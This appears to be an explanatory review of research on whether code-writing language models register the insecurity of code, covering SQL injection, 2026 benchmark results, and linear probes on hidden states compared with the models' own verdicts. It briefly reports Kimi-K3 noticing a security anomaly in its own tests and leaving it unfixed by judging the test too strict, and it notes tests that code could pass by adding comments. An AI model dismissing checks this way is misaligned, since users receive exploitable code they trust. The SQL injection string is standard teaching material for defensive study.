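# Whether code models know which of their outputs are insecure

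## What it means for a model to know that its code is insecure

Large language models now write a large part of new software, and some of that code is open to attack. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents every day at work. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands. Developers review less and less of the code these agents produce, so it matters whether the model can distinguish safe code from dangerous code. Research on this question looks at what a model registers about the security of the code it reads or writes, whether that changes what it writes, and whether it answers correctly when asked about it.

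Take an online shop that lets customers look up their orders by email address. The shop keeps the orders in a database, and its program requests them in SQL, the standard language for database queries. One way to write the lookup in Python is to join pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If a customer types `ana@example.com`, the database returns Ana's orders. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

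```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the text early, and everything after it becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is always true, the database returns the orders of every customer. A safer version uses a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Here the program sends the command and the email address to the database separately. The database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value to compare, so the attacker's text matches no address and the list comes back empty. Both versions return the right orders for ordinary addresses, so a developer who tries the page a few times will see no difference.

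### Vulnerabilities and how researchers label them

The joined query contains a vulnerability, a flaw in code that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner did not intend. Researchers sort such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of software weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The flaw in the example is SQL injection (CWE-89), which *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Generated code also often contains path traversal (CWE-22), where a crafted file name leads the program outside its intended folder, and out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), where a program reads past the end of its own data. Most security tests look for one type at a time, so a program that passes a test for SQL injection may still store its passwords in plain text.

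Any claim about what a model knows depends on labels marking which code is vulnerable, and those labels are less reliable than they look. The most direct way to get one is an exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge of their own tests. In one of their applications, a missing permission check already exposed the data, so the test for badly protected credentials never triggered, although the program had both flaws. More generally, Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that serious flaws tend to sit on rarely used paths through a program, which a test with a limited budget may never reach.

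Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found that many security tests in an existing collection of real vulnerabilities searched the source text for a keyword or an error message instead of attacking the program. A program could therefore pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests and added a check that vulnerable code still fails them when the whole fix is pasted in as comments.

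A static analyser examines source code without running it and looks for patterns that usually indicate a problem. It takes few resources to run, but it raises false alarms on harmless code and misses flaws for which it has no rule. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of programs from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%. Morkonda and colleagues could not get CodeQL to find any instance of six of their target weaknesses, including SQL injection, and asked the language model GPT-4o to look for those instead. The labels for those six then depend on another model's opinion, which is awkward when the question is whether models know which code is insecure.

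The third source of labels is the public record of repairs. When developers fix a vulnerability, the project's history keeps both versions of the function, and researchers label the old one vulnerable and the new one secure. This yields thousands of real examples with little work. But a repair may also change functions that were already secure, and the new version may have flaws nobody has found yet. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, cite an audit that found 20 to 71% of the labels in such datasets inaccurate. They also cite a manual inspection in which many functions were vulnerable only because of the code that called them. The joined query, for example, is harmless if the rest of the program only ever passes it addresses from a fixed list. Of the 5,705 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk assembled, 1,541 include a check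 that runs the code.

### How often leading models write insecure code

Security alone is a poor measure of success, since a program that does nothing can pass every security test. While building their benchmark, Wu and colleagues submitted unfinished projects with no code added, and a handful passed, mostly because the service could not start and so no attack could work. Less extreme cases are common. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task that asks for a function to list the contents of a folder. With one automatically tuned prompt, a model wrote five versions that all withstood attack, but only one worked. One of the failures rejected every absolute path, including valid ones. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, warn that scoring security by itself overstates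 it. The useful figure is the share of attempts that both work and resist attack.

Wu and colleagues measured that share for six leading models of 2026. Their benchmark has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each task, they removed code from a project, from a single function up to thousands of lines, and had an agent write it again from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests check whether the new code works and whether the original attack succeeds.

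| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Between 72 and 82% of the working code could still be exploited. On the SQL injection tasks, the six models together wrote working code in 81.9% of attempts, and 23.7% of that code was secure. The secure share was higher for memory errors, at 44.2%. Almost no code was secure when the defence depended on a policy that the description left out, such as which data a reply may reveal.

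Every task sits at the site of a known vulnerability, and the researchers favoured large repairs in large projects for the cases from public records, so these rates don't represent everyday programming. Easier tests give far lower figures. CWEval, an older benchmark, has 119 short tasks that each ask for one function. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on it worked but were insecure, against 64% of the same model's attempts in the study by Wu and colleagues. The CWEval figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 28%. Al Mamun and Uddin report that 84.7% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's samples on CWEval worked and 81.2% were also secure, so 3.5% worked but were insecure.

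Some of the difference may come from memorization. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data, which would inflate their scores. Memorization seems to have hurt results on the other benchmark, where Wu and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 reproduce the original project's code, including the vulnerability. A model's rate of insecure code therefore means little unless the test is named.

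The rate of insecure code that people still quote most often, about 40%, comes from a 2021 study that tested GitHub Copilot in 89 security-sensitive scenarios and checked the programs with CodeQL and manual inspection. This important early result describes a long-obsolete system and can't be compared directly with the numbers above.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often about the length of a short word. It passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state or, in many papers, its activation. The layers combine information across tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a line of code can reflect the whole line. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute how likely each possible next token is,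 then picks one and repeats the process. Researchers study hidden states because anything in the earlier text that influences the next token does so through them.

A person cannot tell anything from a hidden state by eye. Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property from it, such as "vulnerable". The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

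score = *w* · *h* + *b*, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, researchers run the model over functions with known labels, save the hidden states, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, keep the probe simple because a larger classifier might combine weak hints into an answer of its own, or memorise the training labels, and its success would be weak evidence about the model. The choice of hidden state also matters. Melo and colleagues probe functions that already exist, while Sternfeld and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code.

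This research often uses two scores. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The pair test measures how often a vulnerable function scores higher than its own fixed version. Guessing also gives 50% on this test, but it is usually easier than the AUC because the two functions are nearly identical, so what they share cancels out.

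Suppose a probe gives three vulnerable functions the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and their fixed versions 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, so the probe gets 100% on the pair test. The AUC compares each vulnerable function with all three fixed ones. The vulnerable function scores higher in six of those nine comparisons, so the AUC is only 0.67. No cut-off would sort all six functions correctly.

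Melo and colleagues found this pattern. Across most layers, the hidden states of vulnerable C functions lay further along a "vulnerability direction" than those of their fixed versions in 87 to 88% of pairs. A linear probe judging functions one at a time reached an AUC of at most 0.648. The two figures come from somewhat different calculations on the hidden states, so the difference between comparing pairs and judging single functions may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model's hidden states may rank two versions of a function correctly without reliably showing whether a single function is vulnerable, and a developer normally has only one version.

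When the model answers in words, researchers often use a stricter pair test. The model sees each function separately and must flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one. It fails if it flags both, clears both, or gets them the wrong way round. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs, rather than 50%, so results from the two tests need separate baselines. The stricter test shows when a model flags code indiscriminately, which ordinary accuracy figures hide. On 1,000 pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 flagged both functions 81.9% of the time and got the pair right 11.1% of the time. It caught most of the vulnerable functions largely because it flagged nearly all the functions it saw.

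### Five meanings of "know"

"The model knows its code is insecure" can mean five different things. People often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that information about whether the code is insecure can be read from the model's hidden states. In the shop example, a probe would score the joined query higher than the version with the placeholder. There is good evidence of this in real code. In six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that a probe ranked 81 to 82% of pairs correctly, while the models' own answers were correct for 50 to 57%. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) also reports vulnerability-related information in hidden states. But a model has to represent many features of a text to continue it, and a probe might succeed by detecting a plus sign next to SELECT. The probe could also flag the joined query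 even if the model then wrote another like it.

A stronger claim is that the information affects what the model writes. A probe cannot establish this because it only observes the hidden states. Researchers have to change those states while the model is writing and see whether the code changes. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applies this method, called steering, to several models. Even if the information affects the code, the model may not be able to talk about it. A model might use placeholders only because most of the good code in its training data does, and then wrongly say that the joined query is safe when a developer asks about it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Qwen3.8-Max rewrote part of an image library and included the check that the original lacked, but did not mention the danger in its written steps. On another task, Claude Fable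 5 avoided an injection flaw and explained why without being asked.

A model's direct verdict is what it states when asked whether its code is secure. A model can write the joined query and, one message later, correctly call it SQL injection. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the same agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Because all of that code was vulnerable, the figure does not measure how often the agents would raise a false alarm over safe code. It also does not establish that the agents had registered the flaw while writing, since the question itself may have prompted the analysis.

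A model's confidence that its code is secure is separate from its verdict. If a model gives programs a 90% chance of being secure, about nine in ten of them should be. A model might correctly judge the joined query insecure and still assign 90% to everything it writes, in which case a developer could not use that number to decide which programs to check. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically record whether code is secure but not how confident the model is.

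Finally, a model may fail to act on what it knows. Suppose it recognises, with well-founded confidence, that the joined query is vulnerable, and repairs it by deleting every apostrophe from the email address. This blocks the attack above but also breaks the lookup for `o'brien@example.com`. A model can also notice a problem and leave it unfixed. Wu and colleagues found that when Kimi-K3's own tests turned up a security anomaly, it decided against a fix by reasoning that the test was too strict.

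In their most telling experiment on this point, they reran four of the models with one sentence added to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities without saying which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, so for about a fifth of the tasks the model could write secure code but did not by default. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose by 1.1 percentage points. The added sentence did little for any model on two types of weakness: code that reveals data it should withhold, and code that lets an attacker choose which addresses a server contacts. A general request for security does not help much with these because the model still has to work out what the program should refuse to do.

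## Reading security from hidden states compared with asking the model

A researcher can test whether a language model can distinguish vulnerable code from secure code by asking it, or by training a probe on the hidden states the model computes while reading the code. Several teams ran both tests on the same models in 2025 and 2026. The probes usually did better, and in many of the tests the models' own answers were about as accurate as guessing. How much these results reveal about the models depends on how the teams built their probes and what they compared them with.

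### Building a security probe

Most security probes learn from pairs of a vulnerable function and the version that replaced it. The two versions usually share their author, their project and most of their text, so learning that one project has more flaws than another doesn't help a probe tell them apart. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Weichen Yu and colleagues) used pairs from SVEN, a 2023 collection that covers nine weakness types, mostly in Python and C. So did *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026). *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) used the larger PrimeVul, which has about 4,700 pairs of C and C++ functions from 651 projects.

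The researchers run the model over each function without generating any text, and save the hidden state for every token at every layer. A 600-token function in a 28-layer model produces 16,800 hidden states, each a list of thousands of numbers. Logistic regression needs one list per function, so the researchers have to choose a layer, and then either a token or a way to combine the tokens' hidden states.

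Studies disagree about the best layer. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and got their best results from the last one. In Melo and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model with 28 layers, the vulnerability direction worked well on pairs through most of the network but ordered only 70% of them correctly at the last layer. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so it may drop information that this choice does not require. Wiryadi used a search to pick the layer for each of five models, which selected layer 7 in one and layer 21 in two others. *LPASS* (2025) instead uses probes to decide how many layers to cut from a vulnerability detector.

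The choice of token can matter even more. The last token comes after the whole function, so its hidden state could in principle reflect all of it, but a missing check in the middle may barely affect that state. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem but dilutes a signal that appears in only one line. Melo and colleagues found that the way of combining tokens changed the AUC by 0.117, a large difference for probes that did only modestly better than guessing. Max pooling takes the highest value that each number in the hidden state reaches anywhere in the function. Wiryadi's search selected it for four of the five models.

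The rest is ordinary logistic regression. Training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this loss as small as possible, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to a function:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the N training functions, and *y* is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a fixed one. A predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum if the function is vulnerable and 2.3 if it is fixed. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual functions.

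Training on pairs also makes the probe rely less on what the two versions share. In each training step, every function shifts the weights in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*h*, where *h* is the function's list of numbers. At the start, the probe gives both versions of a pair a probability near 0.5, so their two shifts add up to about half of *h*(vulnerable) − *h*(fixed). What the versions share cancels, and the weights grow along the difference between them.

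A probe's score can still be misleadingly high if its test functions resemble its training functions too closely. Melo and colleagues kept both versions of each pair in the same set, either training or test. This changed the AUC by 0.055 when they read the last token and by 0.016 when they averaged over all tokens. Functions from the same project also resemble each other, so Wiryadi kept each project entirely in the training set or the test set. When Lbath and Amini separated projects in the same way, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, so most of what their probe had learned carried over to new projects.

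Hidden-state probes are harder to transfer to new types of weakness. Melo and colleagues computed a vulnerability direction from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, and tested it on pairs of function versions from the other families. It ordered 84% of those pairs correctly on average, and 70 to 75% when injection flaws were involved. Quite different flaws therefore share some of the signal, at least when the probe only has to compare two versions of a function.

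### Probes against yes-or-no questions

Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the nine weakness types in SVEN, with about 50 to 150 functions per type. They also prompted the models directly, describing the weakness, giving two vulnerable and two secure functions as examples, and asking for a yes or no on a new function.

When prompted, the Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters answered correctly 51%, 49% and 40% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes on the same three models scored 69%, 79% and 82%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference. The team also prompted three CodeLlama models, which averaged between 37% and 44%, but reported no probe results for them.

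The largest of these gaps is partly due to formatting. The 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer 27% of the time, which counted as an error. About 55% of its usable answers were correct, so counting only those would reduce the probe's lead from 42 percentage points to 27.

The probes' test set also seems to have been very small. Their accuracy on each weakness type is always a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten functions per type, or ninety in all. With so few, chance could move the overall figures by 8 to 10 points either way. The prompted models have accuracies such as 43% and 53% on a single type, which are impossible with ten functions, so Yu and colleagues probably did not test both methods on the same set. The probes' lead is too large to be sampling error, but its exact size is unreliable.

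The examples in the prompt helped the probes too. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter model reached 68% when the model read only the function and 79% when it read the four examples first. Security information is therefore easier to extract from the hidden states of the same code when earlier text has directed the model towards the question.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, detected SQL injection fairly well when asked about it directly, flagging 99% of the vulnerable functions and clearing 68% of the secure ones. On five weakness types that occur mostly in C, such as out-of-bounds reads, it called almost every function secure and caught at most 2% of the vulnerable ones. Its overall average of about 55% hides this difference. Yu and colleagues reported no probe for this model, so it is unclear how much one would have improved on its direct answers.

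### Unfamiliar weakness types

The most widely used coding agents run on models whose hidden states only their developers can access. Wiryadi suggests a possible workaround, in which a second model with public weights processes the agent's code and a probe reads that model's hidden states. The probe would have to detect flaws that its training pairs do not cover.

Wiryadi trained probes on Python functions with four types of weakness: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The test used PatchEval, a collection of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in real projects, and excluded every case labelled with one of those four types. In 147 of the remaining cases, the developers had fixed the flaw by changing a single function, so the versions before and after the fix can be compared directly.

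Wiryadi also asked the same five models whether each function was vulnerable, using three kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each method scored the vulnerable function above its fix. The prompted scores come from the model's probability of "yes" versus "no", so they are as finely graded as the probe's.

| Model | Plain question | Question with examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
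| Devstral-Small | 48.6% | 45.6% | 53.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8% | 44.5% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6% | 35.4% | 44.7% | 60.8% |

All five probes did slightly better than chance, with the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals between 53 and 59%. The probes also did better than every prompt, but when the models reasoned step by step, the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. On vulnerabilities of the four types in the training data, the probes ordered 65 to 80% of pairs correctly, so part of what they had learned was specific to those types.

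The models' written verdicts were much less useful than the underlying probabilities. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models gave the vulnerable function and its fixed version the same verdict in 72 to 97% of pairs. They flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the fixed one in only 1 to 13% of pairs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Ranking 61 to 67% of pairs correctly falls far short of detecting vulnerabilities. Wiryadi also scored functions from the four familiar types one at a time, with a fixed cut-off, and got 72 to 77% right, but there is no such figure for the unfamiliar types. In preliminary runs on weakness types that occur mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

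### Attention pooling in REVA

Lbath and Amini built REVA to screen each new function within about a second, while a coding agent is still working. They say earlier probes for insecure code, including those of Yu and colleagues and those in Khatri's *Probing the prefill* (2026), were tested on toy datasets and given code without its context. REVA's prompt includes the function along with a summary of what attackers could control in the project, warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, the places that call the function, and related code from the same file. A typical prompt has 3,840 tokens, about 600 of them from the function.

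The model processes this prompt once and writes nothing. REVA takes the hidden states of the function's own tokens at four layers, between 38% and 85% of the way through the model, and combines them by attention pooling. In its simplest form, attention pooling gives each token *i* a weight

*a*ᵢ = e^(*q* · *h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*q* · *h*ⱼ)

and then adds up the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the list of numbers *q* so that informative tokens get most of the weight. A line with a missing length check can then dominate the result, whereas in a plain average it would count no more than a comment. REVA has eight sets of such weights. Its training loss rewards correct labels for single functions and also rewards a higher score for the vulnerable version of a pair. After training, it scores every function separately.

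Lbath and Amini compared REVA with two agentic detectors running on the same models. VulTriage looks up descriptions of weaknesses and facts about how data moves through the program, and uses three model calls per function. VulAgent has several agents propose possible flaws and check them against the project's code, which takes about nine calls. The test set has 435 pairs from PrimeVul.

| Detector | Model | Accuracy | Fixed functions flagged | Seconds per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
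|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% | 41.1% | 0.93 | $0.90 |
| REVA | Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.88 | $0.90 |
| REVA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.33 | $1.30 |
| VulTriage | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 108 | $9.40 |
| VulTriage | Qwen3.8-27B | 53.9% | 75.4% | 564 | $61.40 |
| VulTriage | GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.2% | 46.0% | 362 | $13.30 |
| VulAgent | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52.2% | 64.1% | 785 | $62.60 |
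| VulAgent | Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 32.2% | 5,614 | $306.90 |
| VulAgent | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.8% | 19.8% | 3,495 | $97.80 |

REVA is far faster and cheaper than the other methods, even though the costs use different prices (a rented processor for REVA, public rates per token for the others) and the times come from machines under heavy load. Its advantage in accuracy is smaller, and on GLM-5.3-Flash the difference from VulTriage is well within the margin of error. The agentic detectors sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, and Lbath and Amini counted those functions as secure, which pulls accuracy towards 50% in a balanced test. VulTriage's developers had reported 63.6% with the older model GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce that result.

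Each model also gave a yes-or-no verdict on the same prompt that REVA used. On the test set, these verdicts were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe, which is close to chance. The model and the context were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

The probe still misclassifies four in ten functions. It flags about 40% of the fixed ones, which would mean many false alarms in ordinary code, where most functions are secure. On the stricter pair test, it labels both versions correctly in 20 to 22% of pairs. That is also below the 25% expected from guessing, but REVA reverses the labels in only 2 to 3% of pairs, while guessing would reverse them in 25%. It gives both versions the same label in the remaining three quarters, so it shares the written verdicts' weakness, though to a lesser degree.

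Most of the elaborate context was unnecessary on this dataset. In validation tests, giving the model only the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, while replacing attention pooling with a plain average lowered it by 4.2 points. The larger drop fits the idea that the evidence is in a few tokens. For GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy fell from about 66% in cross-validation to 60% on the test set. The test functions are more recent than the training functions, as they would be for a detector used on new code.

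### Why the written answer does worse

Part of the explanation is that a verdict has only two values. Suppose a model gives "yes, this is vulnerable" a probability of 0.97 for the SQL query built by joining strings and 0.93 for the version with a placeholder. The probabilities rank the two correctly, but the model will almost always write "yes" for both. Training a probe on equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions puts its cut-off somewhere between the two groups, while the model's cut-off depends on whatever gave it a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

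This can't be the full explanation, because the probabilities are often no more accurate than the stated answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured the probability of "yes" in the six open models they had probed. It was higher for the vulnerable version in only 45 to 55% of pairs, compared with over 80% for the probes. In those models, the information the probe picks up barely affects the answer.

A model's answer depends mostly on the text that the secure and insecure versions of a function share, and little on the few lines that make the code safe or unsafe. If a model flagged each function independently with probability *p*, regardless of its code, it would flag both versions of a pair with probability *p*² and clear both with probability (1 − *p*)². Cichoń and Dmitruk compared 68 models with this baseline. Qwen3-Coder flagged 48% of functions, so the formula predicts that it would flag both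 versions in 23% of pairs, but it did so in 41%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than expected by chance.

A finding by Melo and colleagues may help explain this. Their probes for telling which of two weakness types a vulnerable function had reached a median AUC of 0.877, while their probes for whether a function was vulnerable at all reached at most 0.648. Hidden states seem to represent the kind of code much more clearly than its safety. A function full of pointer arithmetic resembles other code with memory errors whether or not it contains the necessary check, so a model that relies on this resemblance will give the same answer before and after the check is added.

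The position of the evidence could matter too. The model computes its answer at the end of the prompt, so information about a missing check in the middle of a function has to reach the end and compete with information from the rest of the text. A probe that pools over the code tokens can read that information directly from those tokens.

Commercial models with stronger general abilities did only slightly better at giving verdicts. With ties counted as half correct, the best one Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, Grok 4.3, ordered 61% of pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 58%. Both predate the current generation. Outsiders cannot probe them, so it is unknown whether their hidden states contain much more information than their answers. Among 67 open models and variants, probe accuracy stayed between 76% and 83%, even though the quality of their verdicts differed widely.

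### The advantage of training on labels

All these comparisons give the probe an advantage. It learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled functions, usually from the same collection as the test, while the prompted model gets no labels or only a few examples. The probe therefore learns which kinds of code are labelled vulnerable in that collection and what typical repairs look like there. This training could make the probe more accurate than the prompted model even if the model had no hidden knowledge of which code is insecure.

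Two results from Cichoń and Dmitruk support the objection. A simple classifier that uses no language model and only counts the words and symbols in the code ordered 73% of pairs correctly after training on the same labels, far better than any of the verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested activation oracles, which are language models with extra training to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracles, which had not been trained on these vulnerability labels, scored only 43 to 52% even with access to hidden states from the code.

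Adding examples to the prompt makes the comparison only slightly more even. Yu and colleagues included four, and their models still did no better than guessing. In Wiryadi's study, examples from other weakness types clearly helped one model but hardly helped the other four. The results on unfamiliar types in that study are more informative, because the probe had no labels for those flaws either. There, it beat the best prompt by 3 to 16 points. On familiar types, where labels helped the probe most, its accuracy on single functions was 21 to 28 points higher than with the plain question. The two tests use different measures, but a smaller lead on unfamiliar types is what one would expect if labels account for a good part of the gap.

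A fairer comparison for the probe would be a model trained on the same labels to answer in words. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) fine-tuned three open models on each of five vulnerability datasets using LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They tested the 15 resulting models on 417 pairs from the Linux kernel. The best fine-tuned model reached 50.4% accuracy, and the best model without fine-tuning reached 52.1%.

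Fine-tuning mainly changed how often the models flagged code as vulnerable. On the older kernel flaws, Llama 3.1 originally flagged 31% of the vulnerable samples. After training on one dataset, it flagged 90% of them but correctly cleared only 7% of the fixed ones. After training on PrimeVul, it flagged 1% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 98% of the fixed ones, so neither dataset taught it to tell the two versions apart.

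The study does not settle the question, though. The training sets consist mostly of isolated functions, while the kernel samples often span several functions or files, so the models had to apply what they learned to quite different code. One fine-tuned model almost stopped giving usable answers. Zibaeirad and Vieira also did not train probes on the kernel pairs, and a probe might have failed there as well.

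PrimeVul allows a closer comparison. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite results from its creators, who fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. Those models labelled both versions correctly in 1.6 to 3% of pairs and called both secure in 84 to 88%. REVA, which was also trained on PrimeVul's labels, got 20 to 22% of pairs right. But it uses larger and much newer models and was trained on balanced pairs. Fewer than 5% of the functions in PrimeVul's full training set are vulnerable, which may have taught the older models to call nearly everything secure.

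Specialised training did not help much elsewhere either. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models that their developers had tuned for security work. They scored each model by subtracting the share of pairs it labelled in reverse from the share it labelled correctly, and the scores ranged from −3 to +4 percentage points. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to detect vulnerabilities scored 3 points, compared with nearly 10 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B.

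*Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) comes closest to an equal comparison. It reports two ways of fine-tuning Llama models on labelled functions. One trains the model to write its verdict, and the other adds a classification head, which works like a probe except that the model's own weights are also trained. The classification head gave better results, which suggests that reading a score from the hidden states has some advantage over having the model write an answer, even when both methods learn from labels. The comparison is imperfect because only the model that writes its verdict had been through instruction training.

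None of these studies trains both a probe and the model's written verdict on the same pairs, with the same model and the same train-test split. Lbath and Amini plan to fine-tune a model with the probe's training objective, which would come close to that comparison. On present evidence, hidden states contain security information that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. But the published gaps between probing and prompting overstate how much of this information is missing from the models' answers, because part of each gap comes from what the probe learned from its labels. Some of what it learned may be unrelated to security.

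### Reading other people's code

The functions in these tests came from the public history of software projects, so the models were reading code that others had written. A good result is evidence that they can detect a flaw in code they are given, but only indirect evidence about whether they know when their own code is insecure.

A language model computes each hidden state from the text up to that point in the same way whether the model or a developer wrote that text, so a probe can run on a model's finished function just as it runs on anyone else's. The probe may work less well on the model's own code if a strong internal signal of danger tends to push the model towards safer code, because the remaining flaws would then be those that produced only a weak signal. Whether the signal has that effect is a separate question.

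Timing is another difference. The probes of Wiryadi and of Lbath and Amini combine hidden states from the whole function, so they can't show what the model represented at a given moment while writing it. For example, when a model is about to write the plus sign that joins an email address to an SQL command, the rest of the function does not exist yet. Both studies propose trying their probes on coding agents next.

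## What else a security probe might be detecting

A probe that separates vulnerable functions from secure ones may be detecting some difference between the two groups other than the flaw. For example, if most of the vulnerable functions are in C and most of the secure ones are in Python, a probe can do well by detecting the language. The table lists the main alternative explanations for a probe's success, each with a control that would rule it out.

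| What the probe may detect | How it could pass for security | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | The vulnerable examples are mostly in C, the secure ones in Python | Train and test within one language |
| Length | Fixes usually add lines, so the longer version is usually the fixed one | Match lengths, and test on fixes that remove code |
| What the function does | Functions that read uploaded files have more flaws than functions that format dates | Compare each function with its own fixed version |
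| Project | One project supplies many of the vulnerable functions and has its own naming habits | Test on projects that are absent from training |
| Style of synthetic examples | A language model wrote the vulnerable examples and people wrote the secure ones | Leave one generator or batch out of training, and test on real code |
| Leakage | The training data contains near-copies of test functions | Remove duplicates and keep related versions in the same set |

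Two other checks guard against several of these problems. Researchers can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe got 42 to 50% of pairs right with shuffled labels. Researchers can also train a probe on a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing about code. If that probe does just as well, the useful information came from the text itself and the model's training added nothing. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not run this second check.

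### Recognising the kind of code

Melo and colleagues set out to separate what a function does from whether it is safe. An earlier version of their study, then titled "What Code LLMs Know: Functional Identity Without Security Status", probed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in 14 programming languages, covering 25 weakness types. Melo described that version in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs*, posted on GitHub under the username rufimelo99.

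Some probes had to distinguish between two types of weakness in vulnerable functions. A probe could do this by detecting the programming language, because memory errors occur mostly in C and cross-site scripting mostly in web languages such as PHP and JavaScript. However, the probes still reached median AUCs of 0.877 to 0.992 when weakness types were compared within a single language. Other probes had to distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones. Using only the last token, their AUC was between 0.447 and 0.538, about the same as guessing. Averaging over all tokens raised it to between 0.600 and 0.647.

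Paired data can push a probe's AUC below 0.5, which is roughly what a useless probe should score. If a fixed function is in the training set and its vulnerable twin is in the test set, a probe that has partly memorised its training functions will label the twin as secure. This kind of leakage lowers scores, although leakage usually inflates them. It may explain why the last-token AUC rose in the later version of the study, when the team kept each pair in the same set.

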